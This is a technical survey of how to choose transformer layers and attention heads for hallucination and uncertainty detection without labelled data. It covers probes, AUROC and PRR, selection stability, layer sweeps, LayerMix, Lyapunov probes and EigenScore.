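# Choosing transformer layers and attention heads for uncertainty signals without labelled data

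## Layers, attention heads and what it means to choose them without labels

Uncertainty quantification for language models tries to give each answer an uncertainty score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Users can then withhold the doubtful answers or check them by hand. Researchers often call wrong answers hallucinations, a word that covers both factual errors and claims that are not supported by a text supplied to the model. Some scores measure how much several answers to the same question disagree. Others need less computation because they use the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing a single answer, which anyone who runs a model with public parameters can record. But the model computes a great many of these numbers, and only some differ noticeably between right and wrong answers.

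With enough labels (judgements of whether a particular answer is right or wrong), one can test every layer and attention head and keep the best. But labels cost money, and a detector fitted to them may fail on other data. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised detectors on datasets that had supplied training examples and on datasets held out of training. Five of the detectors lost more than half of their average score on the held-out datasets. Because of these problems, researchers are interested in selection rules (procedures for choosing which part of the model to read) that don't use labels.

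### Hidden states and attention weights

Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector. A stack of layers then revises each vector, one layer after another. The vector that layer $\ell$ outputs for token $t$ is the hidden state $z_t^{(\ell)}$. Each hidden state has 4,096 components in Llama-3.1 8B, a Meta model used in several of the studies below. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the newest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

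Within a layer, information passes between tokens through attention. Each attention head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight of an earlier token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query, 128 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 8B according to *AQUA* (2025). The weights for one token sum to 1, and tokens that come later get none. A head's weights for a whole text therefore form a lower-triangular table, its attention map, which Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, treat as a graph linking the tokens. The head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The layer combines the outputs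 of all its heads, adds the result to the token's vector, and then adds the output of a small feed-forward network as well.

Researchers usually get an uncertainty score from a hidden state by training a probe, a small classifier, while the language model stays frozen. The simplest probe computes $u = \sigma(w^\top z_t^{(\ell)} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled answers. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, use a small neural network instead of this linear probe. They also found that the choice of token matters as well as the layer. A probe at the end of the first generated sentence did better than one at the last token, because models often generate irrelevant or repetitive text after they have answered.

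Attention weights can yield an uncertainty score without any probe. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, Llama-3.1 8B answered with a falcon, where gloves and a dagger would have been correct. Vazhentsev and colleagues show that head 25 in layer 29 put fairly high weight on the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Averaging this weight over the answer and reversing its sign would give an uncertainty score. But most heads in the layer put little weight on the preceding token at any point, so averaging over all of them largely hides the drop.

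*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8B model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, which gives 32 candidate layers and 1,024 candidate heads. Groups of four heads share their keys and values, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own attention map. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784 heads in total, according to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025). The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in total. Choosing a set of ten heads from the 8B model allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, too many to search exhaustively with or without labels.

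### Five degrees of supervision

Researchers can use labels to choose a layer or head, and to turn the numbers found there into an uncertainty score. If we separate these two uses, existing procedures fall into five groups.

1. *A position fixed in advance.* The researcher settles on, say, the middle layer before looking at any data. EigenScore, a score computed from how the hidden states of several sampled answers vary, works this way. The convention usually rests on somebody's earlier labelled experiments, so labels have played a part, only at a distance.
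2. *A rule computed on the single input.* The rule uses nothing but the numbers from the answer under assessment. RAUQ, the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, takes from each layer the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, and that head can change from one answer to the next.
3. *A rule computed on unlabelled data.* Here one needs a collection of answers, but nobody has to judge them. In their comparison Wang and colleagues include a score called LID, which estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in around a given point. They read it at the layer just after the one where the estimate peaks, and the choice then holds for the whole dataset.
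4. *A label-free selection rule followed by a labelled probe.* FEPoID, the proposal of Wang and colleagues, finds a layer from the way this kind of dimension rises and falls with depth. A probe trained on labelled answers does the rest. What the rule saves is the training of a probe at every layer. It does not save the labels.
5. *Selection by labels.* The labelled set may be small: TOHA, from Bazarova and colleagues, ranks heads on about a hundred annotated answers. Or it may be large enough for a full sweep, with a probe trained and tested at every layer. If one picks the winner on the test data themselves, it is the oracle layer. That makes a useful yardstick but no usable method, since in practice nobody has the test labels beforehand.

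Published descriptions do not follow these distinctions. Wang and colleagues call FEPoID "training-free", which is true only of its layer choice. Bazarova and colleagues use the same word for TOHA, which trains no classifier but needs annotated answers to rank its heads. RAUQ's inventors call it "fully unsupervised", and that description fits better, although they did set its one adjustable constant on a small sample of other data. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists Lookback Lens as unsupervised, while Vazhentsev and colleagues count it as supervised. The second classification is more accurate, because the method trains a linear classifier on the ratio of attention to the answer and attention to the prompt. Comparing two "unsupervised" results therefore requires checking whether either method used labels, and whether it used them to choose layers or heads or to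 train the detector.

### AUROC and PRR

Labels are still necessary for checking a score, whatever produced it. The commonest measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

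An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for interpreting values in between. If the difference between a wrong and a right score follows a normal distribution, AUROC equals $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Delta$ is the distance between the average wrong and average right scores, in units of their pooled standard deviation. The AUROC is about 0.64 when the averages are half a standard deviation apart and about 0.76 when they are a full standard deviation apart.

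The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, measures what a user gains by acting on the score. One withholds the most uncertain answers, a few more at each step, and plots the average quality of those that remain. A useful score makes this curve climb. Malinin and Gales, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), compare it with two reference curves, one for rejection in random order and one for an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first. In the notation of *ReDAct* (2026),

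$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}$$

where each AUC is the area under one of the curves. The oracle scores 1 and random order scores 0. A negative value means that the score tends to be higher for good answers than for bad ones. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations and summaries, where AUROC forces the researcher to pick a threshold between good and bad.

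Published PRR values are not always comparable, because papers stop the curve at different points. Vazhentsev and colleagues use the first 50 per cent of rejections, because they consider it seldom practical to reject more than half of the answers. *ReDAct* uses the same limit. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) integrates over the whole range. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops after 10 per cent on one dataset and 30 per cent on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each.

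Two selection rules can tie on PRR and differ a good deal on AUROC, because PRR ignores how answers are ordered past the cut-off. In an invented example, a score ranks ten answers, six right and four wrong, from most to least uncertain as wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right, right. Rejecting them one at a time, up to half, gives a PRR of 0.60. AUROC is 21 correctly ordered pairs out of 24, or 0.88. If the last wrong answer moves from sixth place to tenth, where it is ranked least uncertain, PRR is still 0.60 because the first five answers haven't changed, but AUROC falls to 17 out of 24, or 0.71.

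### Measuring stability and what a choice costs

Selection stability is how often a rule arrives at the same layers or heads when the input, the dataset or the sample changes. Suppose that a rule chooses head $h$ on a share $p_h$ of the inputs. The simplest measure is the share of the commonest head,

$$p_{\max} = \max_h p_h$$

It ignores everything below the top. If two heads split the inputs evenly, $p_{\max}$ is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if one head takes half and ten others take 5 per cent each. The probability that two inputs drawn at random get the same head separates these cases:

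$$A = \sum_h p_h^2$$

It is 0.50 in the even split and about 0.28 in the scattered one. Choosing at random among 32 heads would give about 0.03.

Where a rule returns a set of heads instead of one, the standard measure is the Jaccard index, the number of heads that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

Two sets of ten with five heads in common score 5/15, or 0.33, which looks poor for sets that agree on half their members. The index also takes no account of luck. Ten heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share about 0.1 of a head with another such draw, but ten drawn from the 32 heads of a single layer would share about three. A medical study, *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014), corrects for this with the consistency index

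$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

for two sets of size $k$ with $r$ members in common, out of $d$ candidates. Five shared heads out of ten then give 0.50 when there were 1,024 to choose from, and 0.27 when there were 32.

Two interpretability studies show how much overlap occurs in practice, although neither is about uncertainty. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the head sets from three random seeds overlapped by 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares different criteria for picking heads. One pair of criteria had a Jaccard index of 56.4 per cent for exact heads and 69.9 per cent for the layers containing them, while another pair shared only 7.5 per cent of heads. The overlap therefore depends on whether one counts heads or layers, and a low figure may come from the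 criterion rather than from the model.

For layers, exact agreement is too strict a test. Layers 13 and 14 of 32 are different choices, yet their hidden states are likely to be similar. The spread of the chosen depth takes nearness into account. One divides each chosen layer by the number of layers in the model, $\delta_i = \ell_i/L$, and takes the standard deviation of the results,

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2}$$

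Relative depth also allows comparison between a model with 28 layers and one with 32.

None of these numbers depends on whether the chosen place is any good. For that one needs the selection gap, the score at the oracle layer $\ell^*$ minus the score at the chosen layer $\hat\ell$:

$$G = Q(\ell^*) - Q(\hat\ell)$$

where $Q$ is AUROC or PRR on labelled test data. The gap can never be negative, and it tends to exaggerate the loss. The oracle is the highest of many noisy measurements, so part of its lead is luck, and a search over 1,024 heads gives luck more room than a search over 32 layers.

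A selection rule's stability can be unrelated to its usefulness. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, probes at layers 13 and 17 both reach an AUROC of 0.75 on every dataset, which no other layer exceeds, while a probe at layer 30 reaches 0.50. Three selection rules each choose one layer for each of ten datasets.

| Layers chosen | $p_{\max}$ | $A$ | Depth spread $s$ | Mean selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
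| 30 every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 13 five times, 17 five times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 13 five times, 30 five times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The stable rule is the worst of the three because it always picks a layer where the probe does no better than chance, whereas switching between layers 13 and 17 does not reduce the probe's accuracy. A rule can also consistently pick an uninformative head. For example, a head may put heavy weight on the preceding token in every sentence, true or false, and a rule that looks for heavy weight will pick that head every time.

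That last result needs a condition when the choice of head changes from answer to answer and not just from dataset to dataset, because scores from different heads then go into one ranking. Suppose that two heads each have an AUROC of 0.75, that a rule picks between them at random for each answer, and that one head's scores are always far higher than the other's. Half of the pairs of answers are scored by the same head, and their order is right 75 per cent of the time. In the other half, the order depends only on which head scored which answer, so it is right 50 per cent of the time. The AUROC of the combined ranking is about 0.63. Instability therefore lowers the AUROC even though the two heads are equally good, and putting their scores on a common scale would remove most of the loss.

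Low overlap in real data is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the selection gap. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) reports on heads selected by a labelled probe with a lasso penalty, which pushes most of the probe's weights to exactly zero. No head was selected for all four datasets, and the three models had none in common. Different heads may really carry the signal in different datasets and models. Many heads may also carry much the same signal, since a lasso tends to keep one of several near-duplicates and drop the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps.

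When many layers are informative, one can also use all of them instead of choosing one. Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer and averaged their outputs, and the average predicted truthfulness better than the single layer that looked best on the training data. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed AUROC by at most 0.72 percentage points. However, all the probes need labels, and Guo and colleagues still pick one head within each layer by its AUROC on the training answers.

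## How far the best layer moves when labels are available

A researcher with labelled answers can find the best layer by testing every layer. The results show how hard it is to choose a layer without labels. If the best layer were the same in every setting, or if its neighbours were nearly as good, a more elaborate rule could improve little on a fixed choice.

### The labelled sweep

1. The model answers a few thousand questions, and the researcher labels each answer right or wrong.
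2. While the model runs, the software records the hidden state at one agreed token in every layer.
3. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's vectors, with the same settings throughout.
4. Each probe scores answers that played no part in its training, and the layer with the highest AUROC wins.

There are two common ways to organise the fourth step. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, use cross-validation. They divide the labelled examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The score of layer $\ell$ is the average

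$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{f=1}^{5} \text{AUROC}_f(\ell)$$

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) instead set aside 1,000 answers per dataset for making the choice. In both studies, the final figure comes from separate answers that did not influence the choice.

Scoring every layer takes little computing time if the probes are simple. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics processor to score all layers for 5,000 examples. So when layer selection is followed by a logistic probe, choosing the layer without labels saves only about half a minute of computing.

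A plain probe uses the hidden state unchanged, whereas PEP first inserts a few trainable vectors, called prompt embeddings, among the vectors of the input tokens. The frozen language model processes the longer sequence, and a linear probe reads the result at the chosen layer. Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe together. With $M$ inserted vectors of length $d$, PEP has $Md + d + 1$ trainable numbers, far fewer than the model has parameters. Mrykhin and Malykh tested PEP on three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, and three datasets. Compared with a plain linear probe at its best layer, PEP reliably raised AUROC in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 0.113.

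But every training step of PEP runs through the language model. One training run took about 85 minutes for the 8B model on trivia questions and about 27 hours for the 32B model on mathematics. At 27 hours per layer, trying all 64 layers of the 32B model could take 72 days on one processor. A good rule for choosing the layer would save detectors of this kind a lot of computing time, even when all the labels are available. The untuned version of PEP avoids the search by fixing the layer in advance at 0.6 of the model's depth.

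### Where the best layer falls

Lee and colleagues compared layers in three models of similar size on three datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and the dialogue collections HaluEval and FaithDial. The table gives the best layer, with its relative depth in brackets.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 14 (0.44) | 12 (0.38) | 13 (0.41) |
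| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 16 (0.50) | 14 (0.44) | 14 (0.44) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) |

In these nine cases, the depth of the best layer depends more on the model than on the dataset. The depth spread $s$ is 0.10 across all nine, but at most 0.03 within any one model. For Mistral-7B, reusing the best layer from one dataset on the other two would miss their best layers by at most two layers.

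These probes classified answers supplied by the datasets, some factual and some hallucinated, rather than answers the models had generated. In a pilot with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues took the direction that separates right from wrong supplied answers and applied it to the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance, although a probe on the supplied answers had reached 0.943. The best layer for supplied answers may therefore not be the best for generated ones.

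Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a logistic probe at every layer to predict, from the question, whether the model's own answer would be correct. They used 16 datasets covering facts, science, mathematics, common sense and code. The most reliable layers were between half and three quarters of the way through the model. For Mistral-7B, probe accuracy averaged over the datasets peaked at layer 17 of 32 and declined gradually on either side. For Llama-3.1-8B the best layer was 18, four to six layers deeper than in the sweep by Lee and colleagues. The two studies differ in datasets, in the measure of success and in where the probe reads (before an answer or at the end of one), so it is hard to say which difference moved the peak. The average over 16 datasets also doesn't show how much the best layer varies between them.

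The PEP paper directly compared two token positions, reading the hidden state once before the model began its answer and once at the second-last token, after the answer. The datasets were TriviaQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). The upper half of the table gives each model's median best layer across the datasets, and the lower half gives each dataset's median across the models.

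| | Relative depth, before answer | Relative depth, after answer | Layers from the end, before | Layers from the end, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 11 | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.68 | 15 | 15 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.69 | 11 | 9 |
| MedQA | 0.83 | 0.89 | 9 | 3 |

Reading after the answer instead of before it moved the median best layer by four layers in the largest model and not at all in the other two. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude from the per-model figures that distance from the last layer is a steadier guide than relative depth. This holds for the three models, since a rule of "ten layers from the end" is within three layers of every median in the upper half, while a rule of "73 per cent of the depth" misses the 32B model's median by six layers in one setting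 and ten in the other.

The claim does not hold across datasets, where the distance ranges from 3 to 15 layers. It also doesn't seem to hold across model families. In the sweep by Lee and colleagues, the best layer is 10 layers from the end in Qwen2.5-7B, but 16 to 20 from the end in Llama and Mistral models that are only four layers deeper. Each median is also based on three values, one of which means little. On MedQA, the linear probe for the smallest model reached an AUROC of only 0.514 at its best layer, and when no layer carries a usable signal, which layer scores highest is random.

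Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the widest range in *Detection Without Correction*. They compared seven models from 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions, reading the hidden state just before the answer. The best layer was 9 per cent of the way through GPT-2 Small, 45 per cent through Pythia-160M, 47 per cent through Pythia-1.4B, 59 per cent through GPT-2 XL and 85 per cent through an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. They describe this as a systematic change with scale and architecture, but two models do not fit. The best layer was at 25 per cent in Pythia-6.9B, far shallower than in the smaller Pythia-1.4B, and in Pythia-410M it was the embedding layer, at 0 per cent.

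Roy and colleagues suspect that the second anomaly may come from their extraction software, and they have good reason to. Attention has not yet taken place at the embedding layer, so the vector there depends only on the token at that position and cannot hold any information about the rest of the question.

Roy and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning (further training on following requests) may explain why Qwen's best layer is as deep as 85 per cent. But when Cohen and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the tuned version peaked several layers earlier in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Their comparison is better evidence because it holds model family and size constant, whereas Roy and colleagues compared Qwen with models that also differ in architecture and training text.

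The best layer can depend more on the kind of error than on the model. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied models that call external software. These models often default to a familiar name for a tool, and they make more errors when the available tools have different names. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to detect such conflicts. For the choice of tool, the best layer was 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 19 of 32 in Qwen-3.5-9B. For the names of a tool's arguments, it was layer 23 in both. The best layer therefore differed by at most one between models but by three or four between tasks, the reverse of the pattern in the sweep by Lee and colleagues.

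The labels in this case marked which inputs the researchers had constructed to contain a conflict. The probe's output still predicted actual errors among the conflicting inputs, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for the choice of tool and 0.74 to 0.75 for argument names. A probe trained on the errors themselves might peak at a different layer.

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) train a small network, CoCal, to estimate confidence from the hidden states of a model that is learning to solve mathematical problems. They use the last layer by default rather than searching for the best one, because earlier work found richer information about correctness in deeper layers. In their own analysis, middle-to-late layers consistently give strong signals. CoCal may also depend less on the exact layer than a linear probe does, because it has four layers of its own and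 takes as input both the hidden state at the final token and the average over the whole answer.

### How much of the movement is luck

A sweep always identifies a best layer, even when several are equally good, so part of the reported movement must come from the sample of questions. The sample in the study by Roy and colleagues is small. Pythia-160M answered only 48 of 500 questions correctly (9.6 per cent). With so few right answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The probe's AUROC before the answer was 0.481, so the best depth of 45 per cent in this model is meaningless. For Qwen2.5-7B, which got 64 per cent right, the standard deviation would be about 0.03. Its AUROC of 0.630 is clearly above chance, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 for one layer over another might well disappear with other questions.

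Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lee and colleagues had 4,135 examples for TruthfulQA, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.004 at an AUROC of 0.94 with right and wrong answers about equally common. Because all layers process the same examples, their errors are largely correlated, so the difference between two layers is more certain than that figure suggests. Still, a one-layer shift in the peak is not evidence that anything in the model has changed.

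Random seeds also add variation, because they determine how the data is split and how the probe is initialised. There is little evidence on how much this affects which layer is best. Roy and colleagues used a single seed. Ni and colleagues averaged their results over five, which makes the score of a chosen layer more stable but does not show whether a sweep would choose that layer again.

### Plateaus and peaks

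Whether movement matters depends on the shape of the curve around the best layer $\ell^*$. One can measure this by the average loss $k$ layers away on either side:

$$D(k) = s_{\ell^*} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\ell^*-k} + s_{\ell^*+k}\right)$$

On a plateau, $D(k)$ stays small for several values of $k$, so a rule can miss the best layer by a few layers and still perform nearly as well, whereas at a sharp peak $D(1)$ is already large.

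In the sweep by Lee and colleagues the curve is a plateau. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA the best layer, 18, reaches 0.943, and layers 17, 19, 20 and 21 all exceed 0.93. Moving one layer up, or three layers deeper, thus costs less than 0.013. They also tested several fixed positions, and the differences from the best layer give the selection gap of each, averaged over the three models:

| Layer read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean gap |
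|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the depth | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Middle | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Three quarters of the depth | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Last | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Random | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.034 |

The middle layer is on average 2.8 layers from the best one and scores 0.011 lower, or about 0.004 per layer of distance. On TruthfulQA, scores fall much faster toward the early layers. A probe at one quarter of the depth scores 0.085 lower, which is large enough to matter to a user.

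A rule for selecting a layer is useful only if it beats choosing one at random. On average, the last layer performs exactly as well as a random one, so it fails this test. The middle layer is harder to beat. A label-free rule that found the best layer in all nine cases would improve on it by only 0.011 on average. Lee and colleagues found the difference between the best and the middle layer statistically significant in six of the nine cases.

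In other studies, the choice of layer seems to matter more. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, trained probes at single layers of four language models on TriviaQA. They report that performance fluctuated widely with depth, although layers 15 to 32 mostly did better than layers 0 to 5. The middle may also be a poor choice for MedQA, where PEP's inventors found that the best layer after the answer was only three from the end. So far, missing the best layer has been shown to do little harm only for supplied answers, on which almost any layer separates right from wrong quite well.

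### LayerMix: averaging the top five

Guo and colleagues averaged probes from every layer, but LayerMix, a three-stage method from Lee and colleagues, averages only the best five.

1. Every layer gets a cross-validated score $s_\ell$, computed as above with a logistic probe. A strong penalty on large weights keeps the probe from fitting noise in its roughly 4,000 inputs.
2. The five layers with the highest scores form the set $\mathcal{L}^*$. They usually turn out to be neighbours, such as layers 17 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B.
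3. A new probe $f_\ell$ for each of the five learns from the full training set, and the final score is the plain average

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}^*} f_\ell\!\left(z^{(\ell)}(x)\right)$$

where $z^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the hidden state of example $x$ at layer $\ell$.

LayerMix had a mean AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer (the oracle). The gain ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0086 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. LayerMix can beat the oracle because it averages five layers instead of using one. On a wider set of 25 models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, it matched or exceeded the best single layer in 72 of 75 cases.

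These gains are tiny. When Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation under stricter cross-validation, AUROC estimates changed by up to 0.010, more than the largest gain. They acknowledge this and present LayerMix mainly as a way to match the oracle's performance without knowing the oracle. Using three, seven or ten layers instead of five makes little difference, with the mean staying between 0.952 and 0.954.

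Selecting layers by their labelled scores helps somewhat. Averaging all layers gave 0.944. Averaging the five layers with the largest distance between the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers, in units of their spread, gave 0.943, and a set chosen for diversity gave 0.944. All three scored below the best single layer and barely above the middle layer, which scored 0.941. The comparison doesn't include a set of five random layers, so it is unclear how much of LayerMix's lead over these alternatives comes from choosing well and how much from avoiding a few bad layers.

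Roy and colleagues found that averaging layers lowered AUROC by 1.2 to 2.1 per cent compared with a single layer, while concatenating the layers' vectors raised it by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent. The drop from averaging appears to conflict with the other results, but they are compatible if Roy and colleagues' average included weak layers, since Lee and colleagues' average over all layers also does worse than the best single layer.

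### Why Lyapunov probes gain more from several layers

Luan and colleagues report far larger gains, of 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer. Their probe, named after Lyapunov's theory of stability, uses a small transformer to combine the hidden states from an early, a middle and a late layer. Further network layers turn the result into a confidence that the answer is right. During training, the researchers disturb the input text or the hidden states by increasing amounts and penalise the probe if its confidence doesn't fall as the disturbance grows. They expect facts the model knows well to withstand small disturbances better than facts it knows poorly.

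Luan and colleagues report their gains in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, while the other gains are in AUROC. A random score has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, whereas its AUROC is always 0.5. A one-point gain in AUPRC is therefore not equivalent to a one-point gain in AUROC, and no general formula converts one to the other.

Lee and colleagues had less room for improvement, which explains part of the difference in absolute gains. Their best single layers already reach 0.937 to 0.963, and their mean gain of 0.002 closes about 4 per cent of the remaining distance to 1. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the Lyapunov probe rises from 82.2 to 86.5 when it uses several layers instead of one, which closes about 24 per cent of the distance to 100. The Lyapunov probe's gain is therefore also larger as a share of the remaining distance.

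In Lee and colleagues' data, two probes that combined layers both did worse than the best single layer. The first, a logistic probe trained on the joined hidden states from one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth, reached an AUROC of only 0.870. The second, a published probe called CLAP that learns to combine all layers through attention, reached 0.928. Luan and colleagues believe that early, middle and late layers complement one another better than five neighbouring layers do. They may be right in some cases, but Lee and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation.

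The remaining possible explanations are the task and the training. A Lyapunov probe predicts whether the model can answer a question itself, which seems to be harder than telling a supplied true answer from a supplied false one, and additional layers can contribute more on a harder task. Training with disturbances may also suit a probe that can compare several layers. Removing the stability penalty lowers the score by 3.0 to 5.3 points, about as much as restricting the probe to one layer (1.9 to 5.8 points). Some of these differences may be noise, since leaving out the two-stage training schedule raised the score for Qwen-3-4B by 1.1 points. Running LayerMix and the Lyapunov probe on the same generated answers, with the same metric, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

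### The same layer, a different direction

The same layer can be best on every dataset without one probe working on all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 was the best for all three datasets Lee and colleagues used, but the directions that separate right from wrong answers were nearly at right angles between datasets, with cosines between 0.08 and 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, the cosine was 0.86.

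Cohen and colleagues found that a probe trained on one dataset often fell to near chance on the others, although probes transferred between the mathematical datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two of their datasets and tested them on the third. In all three cases, the linear probe's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, and PEP's was between 0.52 and 0.63. Even if a label-free rule chose the same good layer on every dataset, the probe at that layer might therefore still need new labels for each.

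## Positions fixed in advance: EigenScore, Attention Score and Internal Confidence

A detector that uses a fixed formula instead of a probe has nothing to train, so it avoids the problem of probes that fail on new datasets. EigenScore, Attention Score and Internal Confidence all work this way, and most of their positions are also fixed in advance. But the three scores measure different things, so one can't rank them by their published AUROCs.

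| | EigenScore | Attention Score | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score describes | Ten sampled answers to a question | One answer together with its prompt | A question the model has not yet answered |
| Layers | The middle one | One, with 19 to 23 of 32 recommended | All, but mainly the last two |
| Tokens | The last of each answer | All, including the prompt | Mainly the last two of the input |
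| Heads | Not used | All in the layer | Not used |

### EigenScore: the middle layer

A model's answers to a repeated question should vary little if it has learned the answer, and more if it hasn't. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation in the hidden states, because comparing the wording would count paraphrases as disagreement.

1. The model generates $K = 10$ answers to the same question.
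2. The software records the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. These vectors, each with $d$ components, form the columns of a matrix $Z$.
3. It computes the $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma = Z^\top J Z$, where $J = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own components.
4. The score is the log-determinant divided by the number of answers,

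$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. The small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical.

If two answers have centred vectors of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ between them, the eigenvalues are $1 + c + \alpha$ and $1 - c + \alpha$. The score is −3.11 when the vectors are identical, −0.14 when $c = 0.5$, and 0.00 when the vectors are at right angles. Answers that differ more in their hidden states therefore get a higher uncertainty score.

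The evidence for using the middle layer comes from one experiment, with LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. Layers near the middle gave a clearly higher AUROC than the earliest and last layers, and using the last token worked better than averaging over all tokens. Chen, Liu and colleagues then used the middle layer throughout their main evaluation of three models on four datasets. Since that evaluation includes LLaMA-7B on CoQA, test labels supported the choice of layer in one of the twelve model-dataset combinations.

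In the other eleven, AUROC ranged from 0.765 to 0.838. EigenScore beat all four simpler scores on CoQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity (a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it) did better with all three models. The middle layer was therefore good enough to beat the simpler scores in most cases. But the layer comparison covered only one combination, so the selection gap in the others is unknown.

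These figures include a correction called feature clipping, which is applied at a fixed position, the second-last layer. It caps the values in the hidden state at limits set by the top and bottom 0.2 per cent of recent values. This layer comes after the middle one used for EigenScore, so clipping can change the score only by changing which tokens the model samples. In four tests, clipping raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012.

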